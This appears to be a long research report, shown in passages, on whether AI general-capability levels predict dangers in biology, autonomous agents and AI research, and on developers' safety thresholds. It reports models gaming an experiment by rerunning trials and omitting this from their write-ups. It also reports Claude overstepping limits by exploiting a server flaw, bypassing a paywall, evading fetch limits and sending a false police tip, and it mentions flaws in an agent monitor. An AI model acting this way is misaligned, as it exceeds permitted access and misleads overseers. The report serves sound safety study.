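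Models do less well when they have to decide what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test from the start-up Gamow Labs, gave five AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point and had them choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it unprompted. The criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but equally sensible choice. Even so, the results suggest that a model can know more than most specialists and still be poor at choosing a project's next step.

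### The trials of 2025 and 2026

To measure uplift, researchers give some people access to a model and compare them with people who have only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which took place at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the internet. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks.

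The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, who had no models (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Given the internet group's 6.6% rate, that interval corresponds to success rates of 1.6% to 17% with models, so the main result is compatible with models considerably reducing novices' chances or more than doubling them.

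Other measures favoured the models more. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It still suggests that models of that period did not make novices, say, five times as successful.

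The effect is much clearer in work done on a screen. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. The novices' average accuracy was about 5% without models and more than 17% with them. On the VCT, novices with models scored 27.7%, those without scored 5.1%, and experts scored 22.2%. The comparison with experts is somewhat unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The researchers also randomly assigned only 47 of the participants, who had scientific or technical backgrounds, and had the other ten alternate between using models and working without them.

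AISI also found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology experiment, compared with people who used only the internet.

| Trial | People | Outcome | Effect of access to models (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, main result | 77 novices with models, 76 without | Completed three core laboratory tasks | Success rate multiplied by 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
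| Hong and colleagues, combined data | The same | Completed a typical laboratory task | Success rate multiplied by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, partly randomised | Answered or completed on-screen biology tasks correctly | Odds multiplied by 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |
| AISI | Non-experts | Wrote a feasible protocol | Odds multiplied by 4.7 (2.8 to 7.9) |

The last two effects are odds ratios, which slightly exaggerate the contrast with the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues describe assisted novices as 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose from 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. This is still well above the laboratory trial's upper limit of 2.62.

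Smaller studies fit the same pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares trials published since 2023. Two planning trials from 2024 found no significant uplift. In 2025, Anthropic reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4, which were released together, but it gave no uncertainty intervals. A laboratory trial of eight people found no evidence of uplift. In another, of ten people, the group with AI did better, but the trial was too small to be conclusive.

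### Why knowledge helped so little in the laboratory

A written test measures how a model answers experts' questions. In a trial, a novice has to notice a problem, describe it to the model, judge the reply and act on it. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which follow-up questions to ask or recognise when an answer is wrong. Four in ten of the novices with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have shown a problem that they couldn't describe.

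Zhang and colleagues found evidence of this loss even without laboratory work. On their molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. A user can therefore make a strong model less effective, and testing the model alone doesn't measure by how much.

Physical skill is another obstacle. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading a correct description. As the trial went on, participants with models came to think that the models had helped them less, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

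*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the trial's chat logs and notebooks, weakens the case that hands-on skill is the main barrier and that better models won't remove it. It examined one task, which began with a choice that required only computation. The original analysis had counted 56 people with access to models as getting this choice right, but many of them had ordered wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 had begun the practical work with a plan that could succeed, and 12 of these finished the task.

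That raises the apparent success rate of the practical work from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29). The higher figure may be too optimistic for novices in general, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But much of the failure came before anyone needed practical skill, and the models contributed to it by giving wrong advice.

The trial was also too small for tasks this hard. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the core tasks. At the success rate they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

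An improvement on one task can be hard to detect in a trial that measures whether people complete several. In the trial, people with access to models were 1.25 times as likely to succeed at growing cells. If that were the only effect, and success on the three core tasks were independent, the share of people completing all three would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%. A trial would need roughly 4,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

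Models overtook AISI's biology experts in early 2024, but about a year and a half later the largest laboratory trial did not show that they helped novices finish the work. This delay matters for the timing claim because even a biology test gave little indication of when a model would be useful to a novice in the laboratory. Levels of general ability don't measure biology at all, so they would need some other advantage to predict the timing better.

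Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made mistakes in analysis and performed poorly on badly written questions. General improvements in reasoning and reliability could reduce both problems, even if the models gained no biology knowledge. Once models have a certain amount of biology knowledge, a general capability score might therefore predict uplift better than another set of biology questions. Nobody has tested this by running the same trial with models of different general ability.

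### What the null result leaves open

The Active Site trial tested models from the summer of 2025, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. In METR (2026), one of the trial's authors writes that the result surprised most specialists and experienced forecasters, and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the 2025 transcripts, and they expect that new trials could find more uplift. This is a prediction about people based on tests of models, and such predictions can be unreliable. Forecasters had expected 27% of the group with models in the original trial to complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did.

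Most of the evidence on stronger models comes from written work. In 2026, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols with a model's help, compared with 0.37 with the internet alone. None of the protocols was fully workable.

Some evidence indicates that novices already get more practical help from models than the Active Site trial suggests. AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But Hong and colleagues found no reliable link between model use and success in growing cells. The link AISI reports could also arise even if the model didn't help, since persistent people may both ask more questions and finish more work.

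Trials can underestimate what a determined user could do in other ways. METR points out that many participants may be slow to learn to use AI well, and that outsiders may need months to build useful tools around a new model. The Active Site participants couldn't practise or study at home. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to set one up or buy materials. The trial therefore doesn't give a simple upper or lower limit on what a novice could do in reality.

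A large effect in a trial also would not translate directly into harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future version of the trial found a fivefold uplift, and they associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it reflects that causing an outbreak takes much more than completing a laboratory task, including intent and resources.

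### AlphaFold and the screening claim

General models learn mainly from text, while biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein sequences and structures, and predict or propose molecules. AlphaFold, the best-known specialised model in biology, predicts protein structures. It ranks as Superhuman at that one task on DeepMind's levels, but it would not reach the first level on OpenAI's scale because it can't hold a conversation.

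AlphaFold shows that a system with little general ability can still be strong at a specific task. This undermines the reason the screening claim seems plausible, but it doesn't refute the claim, because predicting a protein's structure isn't in itself an ability to cause severe harm. A narrow tool that crossed a danger threshold would refute it.

Whether such a tool could exist depends on who the threshold is about. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes two catastrophic outcomes in biology and chemistry: people with low or moderate skill gaining access to medium-impact weapons, and highly skilled people gaining access to high-impact weapons. A tool that only trained scientists can operate gives novices very little, so even a superhuman one could fall short of a threshold based on novices. A skilled team wouldn't need the tool to explain anything, so a tool with no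 general ability could cross a threshold based on experts.

The screening claim is therefore easier to defend for novices than for experts. The trials provide little evidence about experts, because Active Site tested only novices. METR says expert trials would be substantially harder to run, because expert teams are harder to recruit, success in new research is harder to define, and the work requires more careful oversight.

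Language models can also be specialised to do well in one field without doing equally well in others. Meta's report covers an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, built for writing code and reasoning about it. The model competes with larger ones on software engineering tests, but Meta found it no better than comparable open models at biology and chemistry. Judging it by its software scores would have overstated its ability in biology. However, Meta did not test what a user could achieve by retraining the model for a harmful purpose. Anyone with the weights can attempt this, so an open model's low score at release doesn't rule out a later version specialised for harm.

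### General models that operate specialised tools

A defender of screening can reply that specialised tools are dangerous mainly when skilled people use them, and few people have the skill. A general model might supply the missing skill by choosing a tool, preparing its inputs and interpreting the results. If so, the general model would let many people use tools that previously required expertise, and regulators would be right to monitor its level of general capability.

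There is good evidence that general models can do part of this job. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three tasks that require both biology and software skills, and every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In three laboratory checks, a robot running programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high produced the intended results. This also shows a way to make up for the practical skills that novices lacked in the Active Site trial, at least for work that a robot can do.

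AISI found that agents were learning to use specialised biology software and could shorten one kind of design work from weeks to days, but in 2025 they still struggled to complete it from start to finish. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says the software around a model can enable help that the model alone would restrict. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers.

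These findings support the reply but make screening harder to apply. The general ability needed may be modest, since o4-mini-high is a small model from 2025 that leading models have long since overtaken. A cut-off low enough to include such models would exempt few of the systems that regulators worry about. A user with some training can also make up for a weaker model, so the cut-off would have to depend on both the user and the system.

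When someone releases a better design tool, every general model that can operate it also becomes more capable in biology immediately, but no general benchmark score changes. A regulator relying on general capability levels would have no reason to retest those models. To catch the change, testers would have to examine models together with the specialised tools available at the time, and repeat the tests when the tools improve.

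General models may eventually build specialised tools themselves. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test of whether a model can develop new methods for predicting properties such as protein stability and enzyme function. The test grades each method's accuracy and novelty separately. If models become good at this, high general ability would be a warning that new specialised tools are on the way, but low general ability would still provide no assurance about existing tools.

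## Autonomous work, innovation and AI research

Two levels of OpenAI's ladder come close to describing a danger. An Agent acts on a user's behalf for days, and an Innovator helps with invention. A system that did both well might carry out a harmful project from start to finish, or do the research that produces more capable AI. If a system's level predicts dangerous capabilities in any area, it should do so in this one. The evidence from 2026 consists of research tests, records of work inside AI companies and reports of agents misbehaving, and most of it concerns the order and timing claims.

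The two levels also combine the ability to finish long tasks, permission to act without supervision, and the production of new ideas, even though these can exist separately. An agent may be able to work for days even if its developer requires a person to approve each step. A simple trading program acts without supervision but produces no new ideas. A chatbot may suggest something new in a single reply but be unable to carry it out.

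### Scoring agents on several dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give an agent four scores, each from 0 to 5:

- Autonomy is how far the agent acts without direction from the people responsible for it. At level 2, someone must be ready to take over at any time. At level 4, the agent does everything alone in certain circumstances. At level 5, nobody oversees it.
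- Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its environment with how much that environment matters. An agent with an intermediate impact scores 2 in a simulation, 3 if people have to act on its output, and 4 in the physical world.
- Goal complexity runs from one simple aim to many subgoals that the agent has to balance and put in order. At the top, the agent sets goals of its own.
- Generality is the range of tasks the agent can handle.

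They apply the scores to four systems, all now old.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car has more autonomy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less generality, and AlphaGo has as much autonomy as Claude although it plays only one game. These examples show that a system can act alone in an important setting without being very general. They cannot establish a correlation, because there are only four systems and the researchers picked and scored them by judgement.

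Of the four scores, goal complexity comes closest to measuring the ability to finish long tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating it from the time people need for the same tasks, as a time horizon does. Their autonomy scale measures an agent's ability less cleanly, because it also describes what the agent's supervisors still do. A company could move an agent from level 2 towards level 4 by telling staff to stop checking its work, without changing the model. None of the scores measures the ability to come up with new ideas. An agent that sets its own goals has not necessarily discovered anything, so a profile for AI research would need a separate score for invention.

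Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that a profile can change greatly when developers give the same model new tools or put it in a new setting. The software around a model also affects its test scores. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test from the ARC series in which the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of deleting it, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

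### New results in mathematics

OpenAI's description of an Innovator requires only that the AI help with invention. AI had met that standard in mathematics by late 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. Alpöge says he guided the approach until near the end, when Claude got far ahead of him.

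Another system worked with less guidance. Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, quotes the company Physical Superintelligence on its proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. According to the company, its AI system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. Staff then gave it related open problems, and while working on them it improved the result twice.

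Both cases involved new ideas, but only the system that ran for days also worked like an Agent. Neither case contradicts OpenAI's order. There are two reasons to doubt how far success in mathematics carries over to other fields.

Mathematicians had already stated both conjectures precisely and agreed that they were important, so the systems didn't have to decide what was worth studying. Both proofs were also written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a system can try many approaches and easily discard the wrong ones. Few other fields have such a checker. Hacking is a partial exception, because a program can often confirm that an exploit works. In biology, somebody usually has to run an experiment. This suggests that inventive AI will become dangerous earlier in hacking than in biology, but that is an inference, and the definition of the "Innovator" level neither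 supports nor contradicts it.

### Inventing a training method

AI research has no equivalent of Lean, and models have done much worse at inventing there. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's test of whether a model can discover a machine-learning method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours each on the chips used for training. Both had to beat a strong existing method, without internet access. The score was the share of the human improvement that they matched:

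share = (agent's result − existing method's result) / (SDPO's result − existing method's result)

On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35%. But its method made training much slower, and it had improved its figures by rerunning nearly identical experiments. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the share at 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

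Chance affects every training run, so picking the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. If results vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Both models' records show that they recognised this problem and reran the experiments anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Lean would have rejected a false proof, but a person had to go through this work to find that it contained no discovery.

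Models also had difficulty implementing the idea. While Epoch AI was finishing the study, developers released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Neither matched the original method. Astra rebuilt part of it from memory and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results.

The comparison holds the models to a high standard, because Epoch AI chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most human research projects produce nothing as useful. If a good team succeeded once in five attempts, two such teams would both fail 64% of the time. The test covers only one problem, and it shows that these models could not reliably invent a method of this quality, but not how they compare with an ordinary researcher.

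A different test gave a similar result. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, set agents to work on two research questions that people had already studied but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original studies rejected both of the agents' papers. *Evaluations and Measurement* reports that the study's coauthors recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret the outcome in hindsight. The original researchers may have favoured their own approach to the questions. Still, Kirgis and colleagues found the same failures when they repeated the work with another model and other software.

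Engineering alone can accomplish a lot. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Epoch AI asked the same model for a new training method, but training Luna may have required only known ones. The term "Innovator" doesn't distinguish between these two tasks.

In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats Sol as High in hacking and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement. A regulator who took Sol's failure to invent as proof that it was not yet an Innovator, and therefore excused it from other tests, would have missed two dangerous capabilities.

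### METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic

Despite these failures, AI was already speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's general index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details.

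| Analysis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because other companies tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and that its relevance to messier work is unclear.

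METR's estimate and Epoch AI's test are compatible. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Epoch AI asked whether a model could replace the researchers on one project, while METR asked how much faster researchers worked with help from models. METR also had data on internal models newer than those in Epoch AI's main test.

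METR measured the acceleration by how steeply the general capability score rose, which a model's score at any one time doesn't show. Two companies could have equally capable models while only one used its model to double the pace of its research.

### How partial automation speeds up research

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if it is right, the share of work that AI leads is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research.

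A simple calculation shows why. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of researchers' work and does it in almost no time. If people must still do the rest, and can put all their time into it, they get through projects faster by a factor of

labour speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p*)

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Software here means better methods of building and training models. Capability also grows because developers train on more chips. If software and chips had each supplied half of past growth, and the growth in chips continued at its old rate, then

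overall speed-up = ((labour speed-up)^0.55 + 1) / 2

| Share of researchers' work that AI takes over | Labour speed-up | Software speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

If AI helped only with the 26% of the work that it led, progress would be about 9% faster. To explain a doubling, AI must also be saving people a lot of time on the work they lead themselves. In the last two rows, people still do 10% or 20% of the work, which could include all the important ideas. Automated AI research can therefore become dangerous through engineering, before any system is clearly an Innovator.

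In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works in the opposite direction, inferring from the doubling how much help researchers must be getting. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If software progress is two to three times faster, labour must then be four to nine times more productive. Allowing for new ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

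Output figures also need careful interpretation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. According to the discussion of a post by Kwa, if coding used to take half of researchers' time and they couldn't speed up anything else, even instant coding would at most double their output. An eightfold rise suggests that other work also got faster, or that people now write code they once wouldn't have bothered to write.

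METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and that counting this brings AI's share below 50%. With the exponents above, labour accounts for 55% of the gain if labour and computing power grow in proportion, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%. The objection matters more for policy than for the date, because limits on research computing would slow the acceleration if experiments supply much of the gain, but progress at Anthropic is just as fast under either explanation.

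In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

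The order of these events fits the timing claim poorly. The acceleration at Anthropic began in about October 2025, a year before the best-known inventions in mathematics and at a time when no model could reliably invent a training method. Anyone who waited for a model that was clearly an Innovator would have recognized the acceleration late. People who followed the general scores closely also expected less acceleration than occurred. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz adds that the scores of public models alone could look like a single jump at Mythos Preview, and that the faster trend is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Outsiders who assign levels to public models are therefore using out-of-date information.

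Faster research also makes every other danger harder to forecast. If research doubles in speed, a capability that was twelve months away is now six months away. The gap shrinks again if AI speeds up research further, so forecasters can't assume that the time between a level of general capability and a danger threshold will be the same as in earlier years.

Forecasts of full automation depend heavily on the choice of curve. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A straight line through only the February (1%) and August (26%) figures reaches 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same two points reaches 92%.

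In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a higher general score leads to more research labour, more labour leads to more total research effort, and more effort raises the score again. Davidson sees strong new evidence for the link from scores to labour. Even with full automation, a shortage of computing power could later weaken the link from labour to total effort, and progress would then not keep accelerating.

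### Autonomy and the incidents on real websites

Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy, and the risk of misalignment that comes with it, once general systems were better than 99% of skilled adults at most tasks. AI had probably not reached this level by autumn 2026, despite its results in mathematics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI graded the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on its own regular work by the standards it applies to staff, and they scored 65% on average.

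Yet developers already let agents act without anyone approving each step. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that nobody intended:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
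- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the incidents in hacking tests it disclosed earlier. After those incidents, the company briefly paused some training and hacking tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

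The tasks behind the October cases were ordinary. In one, which Bot Mutiny summarises from an Axios report, Claude was working on an internal statistics project. It requested an access token and bypassed a paywall to get vote counts from Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. In another, which Fortune reported in October 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025 and far less capable than the leading models of 2026. Submitting a web form takes little ability, so its low general capability did not prevent it from sending the tip.

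Morris and colleagues could reply that these agents did not meet their demanding definition of full autonomy. This would save the prediction but make it much less useful, because the more often an agent misbehaves when left alone, the less it counts as fully autonomous. The ladder therefore places misalignment at a level that a misbehaving agent has not reached.

The prediction also concerns what people could successfully hand over to AI, but developers can hand work over before AI is able to do it successfully. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, many agents in 2026 were at about level 4 for autonomy, which means they worked alone in certain circumstances and people were supposed to step in when something went wrong. People can only do that if they notice the problem. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system that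 OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents in July 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the working system.

Instructions mattered as well as ability. A Korean summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), explains that in most cases Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this persistence and thinks some of the failures might have been prevented by stating the targets, permitted actions and network limits more clearly, but notes that real users give ambiguous tasks every day. Persistence also helps an agent on a long task, so training a model to finish more work could make this behaviour more common unless developers also train it to stop. Whether a model stops depends on its propensities, and the correlations across models suggest that general capability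 scores predict these poorly.

Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The models' general ability stayed the same, but their efficacy as agents fell because they could no longer affect anything outside the test. They could no longer send anything to a police website, for example. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix doesn't capture this change very well, since an agent that runs commands on a real server needs no human intermediary and touches nothing physical.

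## What triggers safety rules, and when thresholds were reached

Anthropic cut off internet access after Claude had misbehaved. Safety policies name in advance the abilities that call for extra safeguards, so that developers can act before a model misbehaves. These policies, and the dates when developers announced that a model had reached a threshold, are evidence about the order and screening claims. They are weaker evidence about the timing claim, because there are only a few dates and each depends on a company's judgement.

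### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A High rating triggers different safeguards in each area. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High in biology needs tighter security, as well as protection against misuse before outsiders can use it. A model rated High in hacking needs both, and probably also safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI itself uses it at scale. OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model rated Critical.

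The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes a second group, the Research Categories, for risks that OpenAI understands less well or cannot yet test properly. These risks include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately does badly on a test. The Research Categories have no High or Critical thresholds.

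Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds:

- Known weapons (CB-1): AI significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
- New weapons (CB-2): AI replaces scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.
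- Sabotage: people rely heavily on an AI system that has wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for independent action and deception.
- Automated research: AI fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research.

There is no threshold for hacking. The sabotage threshold depends on a model's use as well as its ability, so an unchanged model could cross it if Anthropic gave it more access.

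The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. Reaching one of these thresholds triggers safeguards. None of the thresholds refers to the levels of AGI, a scale of general ability that Morris and colleagues proposed at the same company.

### Anthropic's numbered safety levels

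Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) grade safeguards according to risk rather than general capability. ASL-3, for example, consists of security measures and protections against misuse. A model with modest general ability would need ASL-3 safeguards if it could help a novice make a biological weapon.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, explains that Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, matched successive levels of capability with the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. At that time, people could also call a model itself "ASL-2".

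Anthropic loosened this structure in three steps. In October 2024, it stopped applying the term "ASL" to models, so that it could match safeguards to specific abilities instead of broad classes of model. In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Since February 2026, it has used ASLs only for the safeguards it already has.

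This counts against the idea that dangers arrive together in stages, since Anthropic had planned around that idea and found it impractical. But Anthropic also made the changes because it wanted more flexibility and objected to binding itself to strict safeguards while competitors moved ahead without them.

The policy's change log also records an early attempt to predict when a model would reach a threshold. The 2023 version called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. The buffer was meant to ensure that a model that passed its danger tests could be scaled up sixfold before it reached a threshold. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in 2024 because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the distance to a threshold with confidence. It still used effective compute to decide when to repeat the tests,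 which it would do after a fourfold increase or six months of improvements to a trained model.

### The EU's test of general ability

As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a class it defines mainly by general ability. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, to train it. A developer can argue that a model above this threshold poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also add models below the threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

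A common rule of thumb shows which models pass the limit:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 405B on about 15 trillion tokens each. The rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smaller model and 3.6 × 10²⁵ for the larger, so only the larger would fall under the Act's presumption of systemic risk. Each solved one of Shanghai AI Lab's 40 hacking exercises. QwQ-32B solved four, although the rule gives only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for it, based on the roughly 18 trillion tokens used to train its base model. None of the three models did well, and the difference between one and four could be chance, but the compute limit did not separate the models that were better at hacking from those that were worse.

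The standard for high-impact capabilities also rises as the best models improve, so a model that matched the leaders in 2025 may fall well short in 2026 while being just as dangerous. The compute presumption keeps such a model in the class.

Developers of models in the class must evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks and report serious incidents. EU law therefore uses general ability to decide who must look for dangers, and the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 lists the risks to examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The law relies on the screening claim only for models outside the class, whose developers don't have these duties. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold are also excluded, because the class covers only general-purpose models.

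### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

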